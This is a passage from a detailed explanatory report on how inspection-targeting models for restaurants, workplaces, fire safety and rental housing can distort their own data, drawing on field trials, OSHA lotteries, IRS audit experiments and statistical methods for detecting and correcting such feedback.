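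The groups differ in ways unrelated to how well FINDER identifies unsafe restaurants. Both cities sort food businesses into risk categories by how they prepare food. About 64% of FINDER's restaurants were in the high-risk category, compared with 53% in all other inspections, and only 7% were in the low-risk category, compared with 26%. If the routine inspections had covered the same mix of categories as FINDER's, their hit rate would have been about 27%. The difference in mix therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and Sadilek and colleagues adjusted for it.

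Timing is harder to adjust for, because FINDER sent inspectors just after customers seemed to have fallen ill, while routine visits follow a calendar. Many of FINDER's visits were also the restaurant's first that year, so the kitchen may have gone longer than usual without a check. In Chicago, the city's own model was already scheduling earlier inspections for some risky restaurants, so the routine inspections were not random. A cleaner test would have sent inspectors to a randomly chosen half of the restaurants FINDER flagged and left the rest to wait for their ordinary visits.

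FINDER's hit rate was also high because its list was short. The departments could spare few inspectors, so the researchers sent only the strongest signals. Of the 2,731 unsafe restaurants that inspectors found in the two cities during the trial periods, 69 (2.5%) came from FINDER's list. A longer list would probably have had a lower hit rate.

The comparison with complaints suggests that complaint records mislead partly because people tend to blame the last restaurant they visited. By FINDER's estimate, customers who fell ill had caught the illness somewhere else in 38% of cases. No laboratory tests confirmed that estimate, but a model trained on complaints would reproduce any such misplaced blame.

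Like the Twitter system, FINDER's search model did not learn from inspection results. Sadilek and colleagues suggest adding those results to its training data once departments use it widely. This could make the model more accurate at first, but it would also introduce selective labels, which the system had mostly avoided, because the new labels would come from the restaurants that FINDER had flagged.

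### Workplace injuries after an inspection

A higher hit rate does not show that anyone is safer. Kannan and colleagues point out in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that a rising rate can be good, because inspectors are finding problems, or bad, because inspections are failing to prevent them. The best evidence on prevention comes from workplace safety, where regulators have chosen some inspections at random.

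Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that the regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. After a random inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the controls (plausible range 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no loss of jobs or sales.

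The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims. An injured worker can file a claim whether or not an inspector has ever visited, so claims, like fire records, depend less on where inspectors go than violation records do.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* studied randomly assigned inspections, but its comparison was not fully random. According to a Department of Labor review of the same name, the researchers did not know the full pool of firms in the regulator's lottery, so they built a control group from uninspected firms in the same industries and regions. Some of those firms may have been selected but not visited, because inspectors had some discretion. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate, noting that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

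A later study of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did have the full pool. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA used a lottery to choose among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, and the researchers followed 13,251 of them. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports that being selected cut serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three. About 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, so an inspection itself cut serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

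The 4% is probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the losing workplaces within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. A simple correction divides the 3% by the difference in inspection rates, 80% minus 24%, and gives about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version of the research, puts the effect at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection, over five years. Both sets of figures imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace, so the gap between the estimates doesn't come from how dangerous the workplaces were. The longer follow-up may explain some of it.

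Johnson and colleagues then used the lottery data to compare two rules OSHA could have used to choose workplaces. One sends inspectors where a model predicts the most injuries. The other sends them where a model predicts that an inspection would prevent the most injuries, which analysts can estimate only because the lottery left similar workplaces uninspected. The second rule could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual programme, and the first rule nearly as many as the second.

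The two rules performed almost equally well, which is encouraging for departments that have only ordinary risk scores. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) stress in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that the model has to predict injuries at the time inspectors arrive, rather than rely on past injury records as OSHA did. But the rules may perform less alike once the model is retrained, because retraining would lower predicted injuries mainly where inspections work, as in the earlier arson example. All these gains are calculated from past records, and OSHA did not try either rule in the field.

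### Home visits in Surrey

Fire departments have much less evidence of this kind. *Interventions for Preventing Residential Fires in Vulnerable Neighbourhoods and Indigenous Communities*, a systematic review, found 79 studies of ways to prevent home fires, and only six concerned enforcement alone. No randomised trial appears to have measured whether code inspections of apartment blocks or businesses reduce fires.

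The nearest substitute is a programme in Surrey, British Columbia. Between 2008 and 2010, firefighters visited 18,473 homes in high-risk areas, in seven waves. They spent about five minutes at each door, talked about fire safety, and offered to install a free smoke alarm. If nobody was home, they left leaflets. The visits only loosely resemble inspections, because firefighters did not enforce a code, issue citations or follow up.

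Clare, Garis, Plecas and Jennings published the evaluation in 2012 under a title, cited in full in *Targeted Residential Fire Risk Reduction*, that describes it as a cluster randomised controlled study. Thomas, Garis and colleagues (2020) describe a weaker design in *Journey of HomeSafe*. The fire service picked addresses in high-risk areas to visit, and the researchers drew a control group at random from high-risk addresses that firefighters had not visited. Homes were not randomly assigned to be visited or left unvisited, and the control homes started with a fire rate 60% higher than the visited homes.

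| Fires per 1,000 homes per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited homes, average of the seven waves | 1.43 | 0.52 | −64% |
| Control homes, average of the seven waves | 2.28 | 1.95 | −15% |
| Visited homes, weighted by time observed | 1.43 | 0.70 | −51% |
| Control homes, weighted by time observed | 2.17 | 1.99 | −8% |

The first two rows are the published results, which give every wave equal weight, although the researchers followed the first wave for two years after the visits and the last for about five weeks. The lower rows weight each wave by its number of homes and the time observed, and they show that fires at visited homes fell by 47% relative to the controls. Only 13 fires happened at visited homes after the visits, so the plausible range is wide, from about 73% fewer fires to 6% more.

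The result also depends heavily on the last wave. Its homes had 30 of the 81 fires that the researchers counted at visited homes before the visits, and none in the following five weeks. Places that a fire service picks after unusually many fires tend to have fewer afterwards, even without a visit. Without the last wave, the fall in fires relative to the controls is about 27%.

Some of the fall may also reflect fewer fires being reported rather than fewer fires occurring. Among fires at visited homes, the share with a working smoke alarm rose from 17% to 46%. An early alarm lets residents put out a small fire themselves, and the fire service may never hear of it.

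Len Garis, Surrey's fire chief at the time, was one of the evaluators. In *Safe at home* (Garis, 2012), he credits the fall in fires at the control homes to the service's other work, such as boarding up vacant buildings and a campaign about cooking fires. That work makes the later results hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues and *Community Fire Risk Reduction*, a journal article on the same programme, both report that fires fell by 57% at 21,408 homes in later waves of visits. Neither account has a control group for those waves, and Surrey's citywide fire rate was also lower on average in 2011–2017 than in the three years before, despite a spike in 2012. The fire rate rose by 12% at homes that got only a door hanger and by 15% at those that got an information package, which suggests that conversation or the smoke alarm reduced fires at the visited homes. However, the packages went to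 areas where fires had already been increasing.

### How far visits would lower the next score

These estimates can be used to check the assumption in the earlier 6% example that an inspection halves a building's risk of fire. The table changes only the effect of an inspection in that example.

| Visit | Fall in recorded harm | Where a 6% score would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection in the 6% example (assumed) | 50% | 4.6% |
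| Federal workplace inspection, Arnold Ventures | 4% | 5.9% |
| Federal workplace inspection, Johnson and colleagues | 9% | 5.7% |
| Home visit in Surrey | 27% to 57% | 5.2% to 4.5% |

If fire inspections work about as well as workplace inspections, retraining would understate untreated risk by about 5% at most, compared with about a quarter in the original example. The scores would also stop alternating under most hard cut-offs. With a cut-off at 4%, a visit would lower a building's risk from 6% to about 5.5%, so the building would stay on the list. Only buildings with an untreated risk between 4% and 4.4% would drop off one year and return the next. If fire inspections work as well as the Surrey visits seem to have, the original example is about right.

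Neither comparison settles the matter for fire departments. A fire inspector who finds broken smoke alarms in a block of forty flats and makes the owner replace them might do more good than a workplace inspector, or less if nobody checks the repairs. The workplace figures also don't measure violations. An owner might fix every cited hazard, which would greatly change a model trained on violations, while injuries fall by only 9%.

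If inspections prevent only a few fires, they distort the fire data less, but their effect is harder to measure. To detect a 9% fall in a 6% yearly fire rate, a department would need about 29,000 buildings in each group, compared with 750 to detect a 50% fall. New York, with about 50,000 risk-based inspections a year, is one of the few cities that could run such a large trial. Elsewhere, departments would have to pool their records or follow buildings for many years.

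### Trials of a single round

None of these trials followed a model through repeated retraining on data shaped by its own use, and no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The Las Vegas trial lasted three months, and FINDER ran for about four or five months in each city. In Washington, the team tested lists from a model it had already trained. Surrey's evaluators measured the effect of visits, not of a model.

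A short trial can overstate how well a model will perform later. Suppose that inspectors using a new model visit 2,000 buildings and find 700 violations, twice as many as with the old list. If most owners make repairs, the same buildings will yield far fewer violations in the second year. To study feedback, researchers need to see whether the retrained model then directs inspectors to hazards it had missed or keeps sending them to the same kinds of building, but the trial would end too early to show this.

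Because of understaffing, fire inspectors in Paterson, New Jersey, have mostly handled complaints and known violations. Data Science for Social Good's *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections* recommends a field test that would include buildings they rarely visit. The test would at least provide labels for some of those buildings.

OSHA's lottery came closest to a test over several rounds, because it ran for ten years and OSHA drew up its lists from workplaces' past injury rates, so an inspection that reduced injuries could have kept a workplace off a later list. Researchers could use OSHA's records to check how often that happened and whether injuries rose again after inspections stopped, but the published estimates cover only the effect of a single inspection.

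## How to detect that a model has changed its own data

A department that keeps using its model needs a check it can repeat every year, and the figures departments usually report don't work well for this.

### What a rising hit rate can mean

Suppose inspectors in the imagined city of 10,000 buildings found 700 violations in 2,000 visits last year and 900 this year, so the hit rate rose from 35% to 45%. The model may have chosen better buildings. Inspectors may have become stricter, which is one possible reason for Chicago's rising hit rates. Or the feedback loop may be reinforcing the model's predictions, if past citations raise a building's score and inspectors look harder at buildings with high scores. The hit rate is the same in all three cases, but other figures would differ.

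| Cause of the rise | Violations in a random sample of unvisited buildings | Second visit by an inspector who does not know the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses better | Fall from 10% to 7.5% | Finds as many as the first |
| All inspectors are stricter | Rise from 10% to about 13% | Finds as many as the first |
| Inspectors are stricter only where scores are high | Stay at 10% | Finds fewer than the first |

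A stable count can also be misleading. Washington, D.C. lists about 4,500 vacant properties, and their share of all lots has stayed near 3% since 2013, although inspectors make more visits every year. In its *Strategic Enforcement Plan* for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, the DC Department of Buildings reasons that it must be finding nearly all vacant properties, because more visits would otherwise have raised the count. That follows only if the extra visits reached new places. If inspectors were rechecking listed properties or responding to the same complaints, the share could stay at 3% however many other vacant properties they missed.

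### D.C.'s evaluation statute

The D.C. Council's *Proactive Inspection Program Act of 2024* requires a report evaluating the algorithm that chooses rental buildings for inspection. The report must include the model's accuracy (the share of buildings it classifies correctly), precision (the share of flagged buildings that have a violation), recall (the share of all violations that are in flagged buildings), F1 score (which combines precision and recall), AUC, and Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome).

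In the imagined city, the model flagged 2,000 buildings and inspectors visited all of them, but 800 of the city's 1,500 violations were in other buildings. If analysts calculate these statistics from inspected buildings alone, they leave out those 800 violations.

| Statistic | From inspected buildings | True value for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 35% | 35% |
| Recall | 100% | 47% |
| F1 score | 0.52 | 0.40 |
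| Accuracy | 35% | 79% |

If inspectors visit only the fifth of buildings that the model ranks riskiest, their results give the correct value only for precision, which here is the hit rate. The AUC would measure only how well the model ranks buildings within that fifth. Counting the unvisited buildings as clean also gives misleading results. If the model forecast a 5% risk for each of them and 10% actually had violations, their Brier score would appear to be a nearly perfect 0.0025, when the true figure is 0.0925.

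The act's inspection schedule would be more useful for detecting a loop than its list of statistics. The schedule divides rental properties with three or more units into two tiers, and inspectors must visit Tier 1 at least every two years and Tier 2 at least every six. After six years, every property would have an inspection result, and the department would have to publish its results by tier. But the evaluation report is due 90 days after the act takes effect, before the algorithm's use could have changed much, and the act requires only a plan for later evaluations.

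The act also permits the mistake in the urn model. The 12 factors that the algorithm may use include the number of violations found at a property but not the number of visits. Of two identical buildings, the one in Tier 1 would get three times as many visits and could receive about three times as many citations, which would help keep it in Tier 1.

None of this is in force because the act applies only once the city budgets for it. The Children's Law Center (2026), which represents families in unsafe housing, urged the Council to fund it in the 2027 budget. The D.C. Council's *Subject to Funding Legislation quarterly report* (2026), dated 15 July, still lists it as "NOT FUNDED", with an estimated cost of $7.2 million over the city's financial plan. A bill to amend the act would raise the total to $32.7 million.

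The DC Department of Buildings says the algorithm nonetheless drives its proactive housing inspections. It reports 22,427 of these in fiscal 2025, about half of all housing code inspections. In fiscal 2026, the department began adding more of the act's 12 factors to the algorithm. It promises to evaluate the algorithm's effectiveness as the algorithm changes but doesn't say how.

### Random visits to low-scored buildings

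The most direct check is to send inspectors to a random sample of the buildings that the model would skip. How much they can learn depends on the size of the sample. If 100 visits find no violations, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate has a 5% chance of producing 100 clean visits in a row. In the imagined city, 3% of the unvisited buildings would mean 240 violations.

In the earlier example, the model forecasts a 5% violation rate among the 8,000 unvisited buildings, but the true rate is 10%. A department needs about 185 random visits to these buildings to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. The visits would find about 18 violations, compared with the model's forecast of 9. If they replaced the lowest-scoring visits on the ordinary list, about a quarter of which would find a violation, the department would find about 28 fewer violations that year, or 4% of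 its total. For D.C., 185 visits would be less than 1% of its proactive housing inspections.

Smaller errors take many more visits to detect. Telling a rate of 7.5% from an expected 10% takes more than 1,000 visits, and comparing two yearly samples takes about 2,000 in each year. Few departments could therefore use random visits to confirm that better targeting had reduced the number of missed violations (the first row of the table of causes). Departments could still use them to find out whether the model was missing twice as many violations as it forecast.

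D.C. would need a large sample to test its claim about vacant properties. If inspectors visited 100 unlisted lots and found none vacant, the vacancy rate among unlisted lots could still be 3%, which would mean the city had missed as many vacant properties as it already knows about. To show that it had missed no more than a tenth of that number, the department would need about 1,000 visits that found none. It estimates that an inspector can make 2,220 exterior checks a year, so one inspector could make these visits in less than six months.

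Refusals make a random sample less representative. D.C.'s act generally lets tenants refuse entry, and the department may substitute another flat when a consent form doesn't come back, which turns the random sample into a sample of willing tenants. If inspectors get into 148 of 185 homes and find violations in 15, the rate among the homes they entered is 10%, but the rate for all 185 could be from 8% to 28%.

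A random sample also doesn't show what caused an error. If the model's forecast for low-scored buildings is wrong, the cause could as easily be a new housing code as the use of the model.

### Buildings on either side of the cut-off

A department that inspects strictly by score has a natural experiment at its cut-off. In the imagined city, a building that scores 0.251 gets a visit and one that scores 0.249 does not, although they are almost equally risky. If the buildings just above the line have fewer fires over the next year than those just below it, the visits are the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

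This method needs an outcome that somebody records on both sides of the line, such as fires, and many buildings close to the line. Detecting a fall in the yearly fire rate from 6% to 3% would again take about 750 buildings in each group, which in the imagined city would be every building ranked from 1,251st to 2,750th. Buildings that far apart in rank are no longer alike. Analysts can adjust for this by fitting a trend on each side of the line, but that usually requires several times as many buildings as a lottery would. They can also use a narrower band and pool several years. The result applies only to buildings near the line and gives little information about the most dangerous ones.

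Analysts can use the scores themselves as the outcome by plotting each building's score next year against its score this year. If the model uses inspection history as an input, the curve will break at this year's inspection cut-off, because buildings just above it now have a recent visit, and perhaps a citation, on file. The size of the break is the effect of one year's visits on the scores. Every building has a score, so this check requires no extra inspections. It doesn't show whether the new scores are better or worse than the old ones. It also misses changes to the model's weights, because a model that doesn't use inspection history will produce a smooth curve even if retraining has made all its scores too low.

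Both comparisons fail if staff override the list. Where supervisors edit schedules by hand, as in New York, inspectors skip some buildings above the line and visit some below it. Analysts can still compare all the buildings above the line with all those below it, but the difference between the groups will be smaller and harder to detect.

### Records that do not depend on inspectors

An agency can use records of fires, injury claims and hospital visits to test a model's scores for unvisited buildings without extra inspections. Suppose a model forecasts fires at 1% of 8,000 unvisited buildings each year, but the true rate is 1.5%. After six months there would be about 60 fires instead of the expected 40, a gap that would rarely occur by chance.

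An independent record may cover a different hazard from the one the model predicts. A department that predicts violations could find from fire records that its low-scored buildings rarely burn, and still be missing most of the mould and broken locks. The record must also identify the building, which hospital records often don't.

D.C.'s Department of Buildings plans to photograph every street once a year from a vehicle and use AI software to mark possible violations. It thinks this could replace the fieldwork of 100,000 inspections. The survey would label the exterior of every building, whatever its risk score, giving D.C. an independent record. But D.C.'s 2018 pilot suggests that exterior checks can miss a lot, and the software would add its own errors.

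### A second inspector

Changes in strictness are easiest to detect when two inspectors visit the same building within a day or two, before the owner makes repairs, and neither sees the other's report. Suppose that they visit 200 buildings. The first cites 60, the second cites 50, and 40 are on both lists. The first inspector cited 40 of the second's 50 buildings (80%), and the second cited 40 of the first's 60 (67%). If they work independently and cite only real violations, the estimated number of buildings with a violation is

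60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Together they cited 70 hazards, so there are about five that neither found. The estimate will be too low if some hazards, such as faulty wiring inside a wall, are hard for anyone to see.

To test whether the score influences the inspector, the department shows it to one inspector in each pair and hides it from the other. If the inspectors who see the scores cite more high-scored buildings than their partners but no more low-scored ones, the scores are changing the labels. This takes two visits for every label, and it gives no information about buildings that nobody visits.

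Chicago's auditors could compare successive inspectors using existing records, without extra visits. But months passed between inspections, so a violation could appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the inspector.

### Standard drift tests

Software for monitoring models usually includes drift tests, which flag changes in the data. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare the inputs of old and new cases from tests that track the model's errors. It also notes that a change in the data does not always make a model worse.

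Labels often arrive late or not at all, so organisations commonly track the model's inputs instead. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that an alarm about the inputs does not show how the model's performance has changed. A fault in the software that prepares the data can trigger the same alarm. Their method recreates each kind of change on older data with known labels and measures how much the model's performance drops. An inspection department's older data would have to include low-scored buildings.

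Testing building traits and inspection history separately for drift can give a clue to the cause. A building's age and size change slowly, whereas the time since its last visit and its number of citations change as soon as a model redirects inspectors. If only the inspection history triggers an alarm, that points to a change in inspections. The model may not have caused that change, because hiring ten inspectors would also trigger the alarm.

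No test on the data alone can fully establish why the data changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) shows that changes with different causes can look the same in the records. In its example, doctors prescribe a treatment mostly to severely ill patients. If the share of severe cases changes and nobody records severity, the treatment will appear to work better or worse, although its effect is the same. The same problem arises when inspectors choose buildings for unrecorded reasons. Responses to the model and outside changes also usually occur together. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) represents each period's data as a mixture of the two, with a weight that can vary over time.

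Error-tracking tests can also miss a feedback loop because the loop can make errors rarer. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, simulated data in which predictions attracted more cases of the kind predicted. An error-tracking test called DDM never detected the change. They also used ADWIN to track the inputs. When they paired it with a model that caused feedback, it detected all but the weakest feedback, but it can't tell whether the model or something else caused a change.

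### A detector for changes that predictions cause

Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore built a detector for what they call *performative drift*, a change in the data that a model's own predictions cause. The detector, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), deliberately makes predictions in a pattern and looks for the same pattern in the data. It works in stages:

1. The system sets its model aside and divides one input, such as income, into bands. It predicts "yes" for every case in one band, "no" in the next, and so on.
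2. After a fixed number of cases, 1,000 in most of the experiments, it swaps the predictions, so that "yes" bands become "no" bands. It keeps swapping until the end of the test, after 100,000 cases.
3. For each period between swaps, it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. It calculates how much the share of correct predictions changed, and does the same for incorrect ones.
4. A statistical test checks whether the two sets of changes differ. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the detector reports performative drift.

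Suppose a lender approves everyone in one income band and word gets around, so more people from that band apply. When the lender switches to approving everyone in the next band, applications start to rise there instead. A recession could also change who applies, but its effects would be unlikely to match the timing of the lender's switch.

The researchers tested the detector on simulated data and on three real datasets to which they had added artificial feedback. It detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time in the drinking water and loan data. It failed on the credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were positive. When there was no feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment, although they had set the test's threshold at 1%. Detection also got worse when outside changes came more often than the swaps, or when a working model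 handled a quarter of the cases.

The detector has to run before the model becomes performatively stable, because after that there is no drift to detect. A department that has used its model for ten years may already have reached this point, with scores that no longer change but are still wrong.

CB-PDD is also a poor fit for inspections in other ways. It looks for changes in the kinds of case that arrive, but the set of apartment buildings in a city changes little. A test of 100,000 cases would take the imagined city ten years if it counted each building once a year. The method also depends on deliberately wrong predictions, so a fire department would have to skip buildings that inspectors know are dangerous. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs replacing where misclassification is unethical, and that nobody has tested it in practice.

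### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simpler test of whether predictions change outcomes. They assign each case a "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, record what happens, and compare the two groups. Comparing outcomes under a model's real predictions would not work, because the model gives different predictions to different kinds of case. If a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups, the number of cases required in each is

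N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

If the fire rate is 6% without visits and 3% with them, the formula gives 367 buildings per group, about half the 750 calculated earlier. At that size, an average result only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. A department that wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about twice as many buildings.

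Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on records from an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test detected an effect of placement on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000. They conclude that deploying a model may be wrong where such effects are too subtle to detect affordably and no other method can find them.

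An inspection department could run this test without skipping any planned visits if it randomised what it tells inspectors. It would send them to the buildings it had already planned to visit and mark each one "high risk" or "low risk" at random. If the "high risk" mark raised the hit rate from 35% to 45%, about 375 visits in each group would be enough to detect the difference. However, the marks would be misleading, and some inspectors might hurry through a dangerous building marked "low risk". Leaving half the addresses unmarked would be safer. The test can also miss effects that cancel out, for example if the mark made some inspectors stricter and others more lenient.

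### Watching the cases that nobody treated

Hospitals have the same problem with models that predict complications, because doctors treat patients with high scores. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) monitor only the untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment could not have changed.

Untreated patients mostly have low scores, so their overall complication rate is a poor measure of the model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues instead compare outcomes with forecasts among patients who have the same score. They use a *CUSUM chart*, which keeps a running total of the gaps between outcomes and forecasts and raises an alarm when the total since any earlier date exceeds a limit. To set the limit, they simulate many sequences of outcomes in which the model is still as accurate as it was at the start.

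The method is valid if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It can also be valid when doctors act on unrecorded information, if the resulting bias stays constant over time. A fire inspector who always skips tidy-looking buildings might produce a constant bias, but a new supervisor with different habits would change it.

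This method could find the error in the earlier 6% example, where the stable score of 4.6% matched the overall fire rate. With 10,000 buildings, the 5,400 or so that inspectors didn't visit would have about 320 fires a year, compared with the 250 forecast from their scores. The visited buildings would have fewer fires than forecast, so the two errors would cancel out in the overall rate. A CUSUM chart of the unvisited buildings alone would reveal the error within a year.

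That works only because the department in the example chooses buildings by lottery. With a hard cut-off, none of the highest-risk buildings would go uninspected. Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulation where doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%. When the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when doctors relied less on the scores.

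The researchers also tested the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers listed new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients, and the effects of the virus as possible causes. The method detected that the model had become less accurate, but finding the cause would have required an investigation. When the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, the chart raised no alarm.

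*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six monitoring procedures in simulations of a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Precision calculated in the ordinary way is too low here, as it is for a fire model whose visits prevent fires. One remedy is to choose at random whom to treat and weight the outcomes as in the correction to the urn model. If a fire department visited a random 80% of its high-scored buildings, each unvisited one would count five times in the estimate of the risk without a visit.

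An unadjusted procedure was the fastest to detect a problem in some simulations and among the slowest in others. The most powerful adjusted procedure checked whether the forecasts were too extreme for any group of patients. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with a lottery, but with ordinary records it relies on the assumption that doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information. The lottery helped the other adjusted procedures mainly when the change affected the less common treatment.

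Fybish and Susnjak's review of performative prediction lists both CB-PDD and this kind of monitoring, but nobody appears to have tried either on fire, health or housing inspections. D.C.'s 2018 housing pilot could have become a simpler yearly check if it had included a matching random sample.

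## How to correct the data, the model and the choice of inspections

A department whose model has changed its own data can correct the records, the model, or the rule that chooses the next visits. These corrections depend on one another. Analysts can reweight a record only if they know how likely its building was to be visited, and they can learn what visits achieve only if inspectors did not visit some similar buildings.

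### Weighting each record by its selection probability

Suppose that a district has 1,000 buildings. Inspectors visit all 100 high-scored buildings and find 40 violations. The other 900 enter a lottery with a *selection probability* of 0.05, which sends inspectors to 45 of them, and they find 9 violations. The raw records show 49 violations in 145 visits, or 34%. But each low-scored building that inspectors visited represents 20 buildings in the lottery, so analysts divide each violation by the selection probability of the building:

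(40 ÷ 1 + 9 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 220 ÷ 1,000 = 22%

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which also corrects the urn model. Its estimates are right on average over many lotteries, but the estimate from a single lottery can be far off. If the 45 visits had found 12 violations instead of 9, the estimate would be 28%. The margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, nearly all of it because there are so few lottery visits. Doubling those visits to 90 would narrow the margin to about 7 points.

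The raw records give the right rate within each group, 40% and 20%. The overall rate is wrong because high-scored buildings make up 10% of the district but 69% of the visits. A retrained model can reproduce that imbalance if it is too simple to treat the two groups separately, because it will mostly fit the 100 high-scored buildings rather than the other 900. Analysts can prevent this by counting each lottery record 20 times when they fit the model.

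Weighting fails for buildings that have no chance of selection. Suppose a supervisor always strikes 200 of the low-scored buildings off the list because they stand behind locked gates. The lottery covers the other 700, and inspectors find 7 violations in 35 visits. The weighted estimate is then 180 violations in 800 buildings. The remaining 200 could have anywhere from 0 to 200 violations, so the rate for the whole district could be anywhere from 18% to 38%, even before accounting for sampling error. A very small chance of selection is almost as bad. If inspectors find a violation in a building with a selection probability of 0.001, it adds 100 percentage points to the district's estimate.

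The department has to record each building's probability of a visit beforehand, because nobody can work it out later from a schedule that supervisors have edited by hand, as New York's do. Complaints also complicate the calculation because they raise a building's chance of a visit above what the lottery gave it. The simplest solution is to estimate the citywide rate from lottery visits alone, and to visit every building the lottery draws, even if a complaint brought an inspector there last month.

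Weighting also cannot recover violations that inspectors miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjusts the results of its random audits for errors that its examiners fail to detect. The adjustment raised its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In a pilot, two groups of examiners independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems.

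### Dividing visits between finding and learning

Every lottery visit takes time that an inspector could have spent at a building with a higher score. Rules for dividing visits between the lottery and the high-scoring buildings range from very simple ones to methods mathematicians developed for the multi-armed bandit problem.

The simplest rule, known as *epsilon-greedy*, sends a fixed share of visits to buildings drawn at random and the rest to the buildings with the highest scores. The random draw ignores what the department already knows, so a building of a familiar kind is as likely to be picked as one of an unfamiliar kind.

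*Optimistic* rules send inspectors where records are thin, much as Flint's researchers favoured digs at uncertain homes. They rank each kind of building by the highest violation rate that is plausible given its records. In the earlier example, ten clean visits to laundries are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. If the department has visited 400 bakeries and found violations in 15%, their rate is unlikely to be above 18%. An optimistic department would therefore go back to the laundries and discover their true rate of 20%. But an optimistic rule always picks the same buildings from the same records, so every selection probability is 0 or 1 and analysts cannot use the weights.

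A third kind of rule keeps a lottery but tilts it towards high scores. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, the study of tax audits by Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, proposes a version called *adaptive bin sampling*. It works as follows:

1. Select a few of the highest scores for certain.
2. Sort the remaining cases into bands with similar scores.
3. Draw a band at random, with a higher chance for bands with higher scores, and then draw a case at random from that band.
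4. Repeat until the visits run out, and weight each result by the inverse of its selection probability.

One setting controls how steeply the chances rise with the score, and another guarantees every band a minimum chance.

The imagined city of 10,000 buildings could adopt a simple form of this. Of its 2,000 visits, 1,400 might go to the highest-scored buildings, 400 to buildings drawn by lottery from the next 800, and 200 to buildings drawn by lottery from the remaining 7,800. The selection probabilities would be 1, 0.5 and 0.026. If the hit rate fell evenly from 45% at the top of the list to 25% at the 2,000th building, inspectors would find about 660 violations instead of 700, a loss of 6%. The department would gain an estimate of the violations in the 7,800 low-scored buildings (about 750, give or take 310) and a fair comparison of visited and unvisited buildings in the middle band. It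 would make up the loss if the results let it move 200 visits from buildings with a 25% hit rate to buildings with a 45% hit rate.

### The tax audit experiment

Henderson and colleagues tested these rules on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Since the results of all those audits were known, they could treat the sample as a complete population and replay the selection year by year. Each year a rule selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns and produced an estimate of the average correction for the whole population. The results of the selected audits became available to the rule a year later. The selections in the first two years were random. They repeated the exercise 20 times with different subsets of the data.

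| Rule | Tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest scores only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest scores, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
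| Adaptive bin sampling, first setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, second setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Choosing every audit at random lost more than two-thirds of the revenue. Choosing a tenth of them at random lost about 5%, and that loss may be chance, because the confidence intervals of all the rules except the fully random one overlapped. Choosing audits by score alone produced a substantially wrong estimate of the population. In the imagined city, a 16% error on 1,500 violations would be about 240 buildings.

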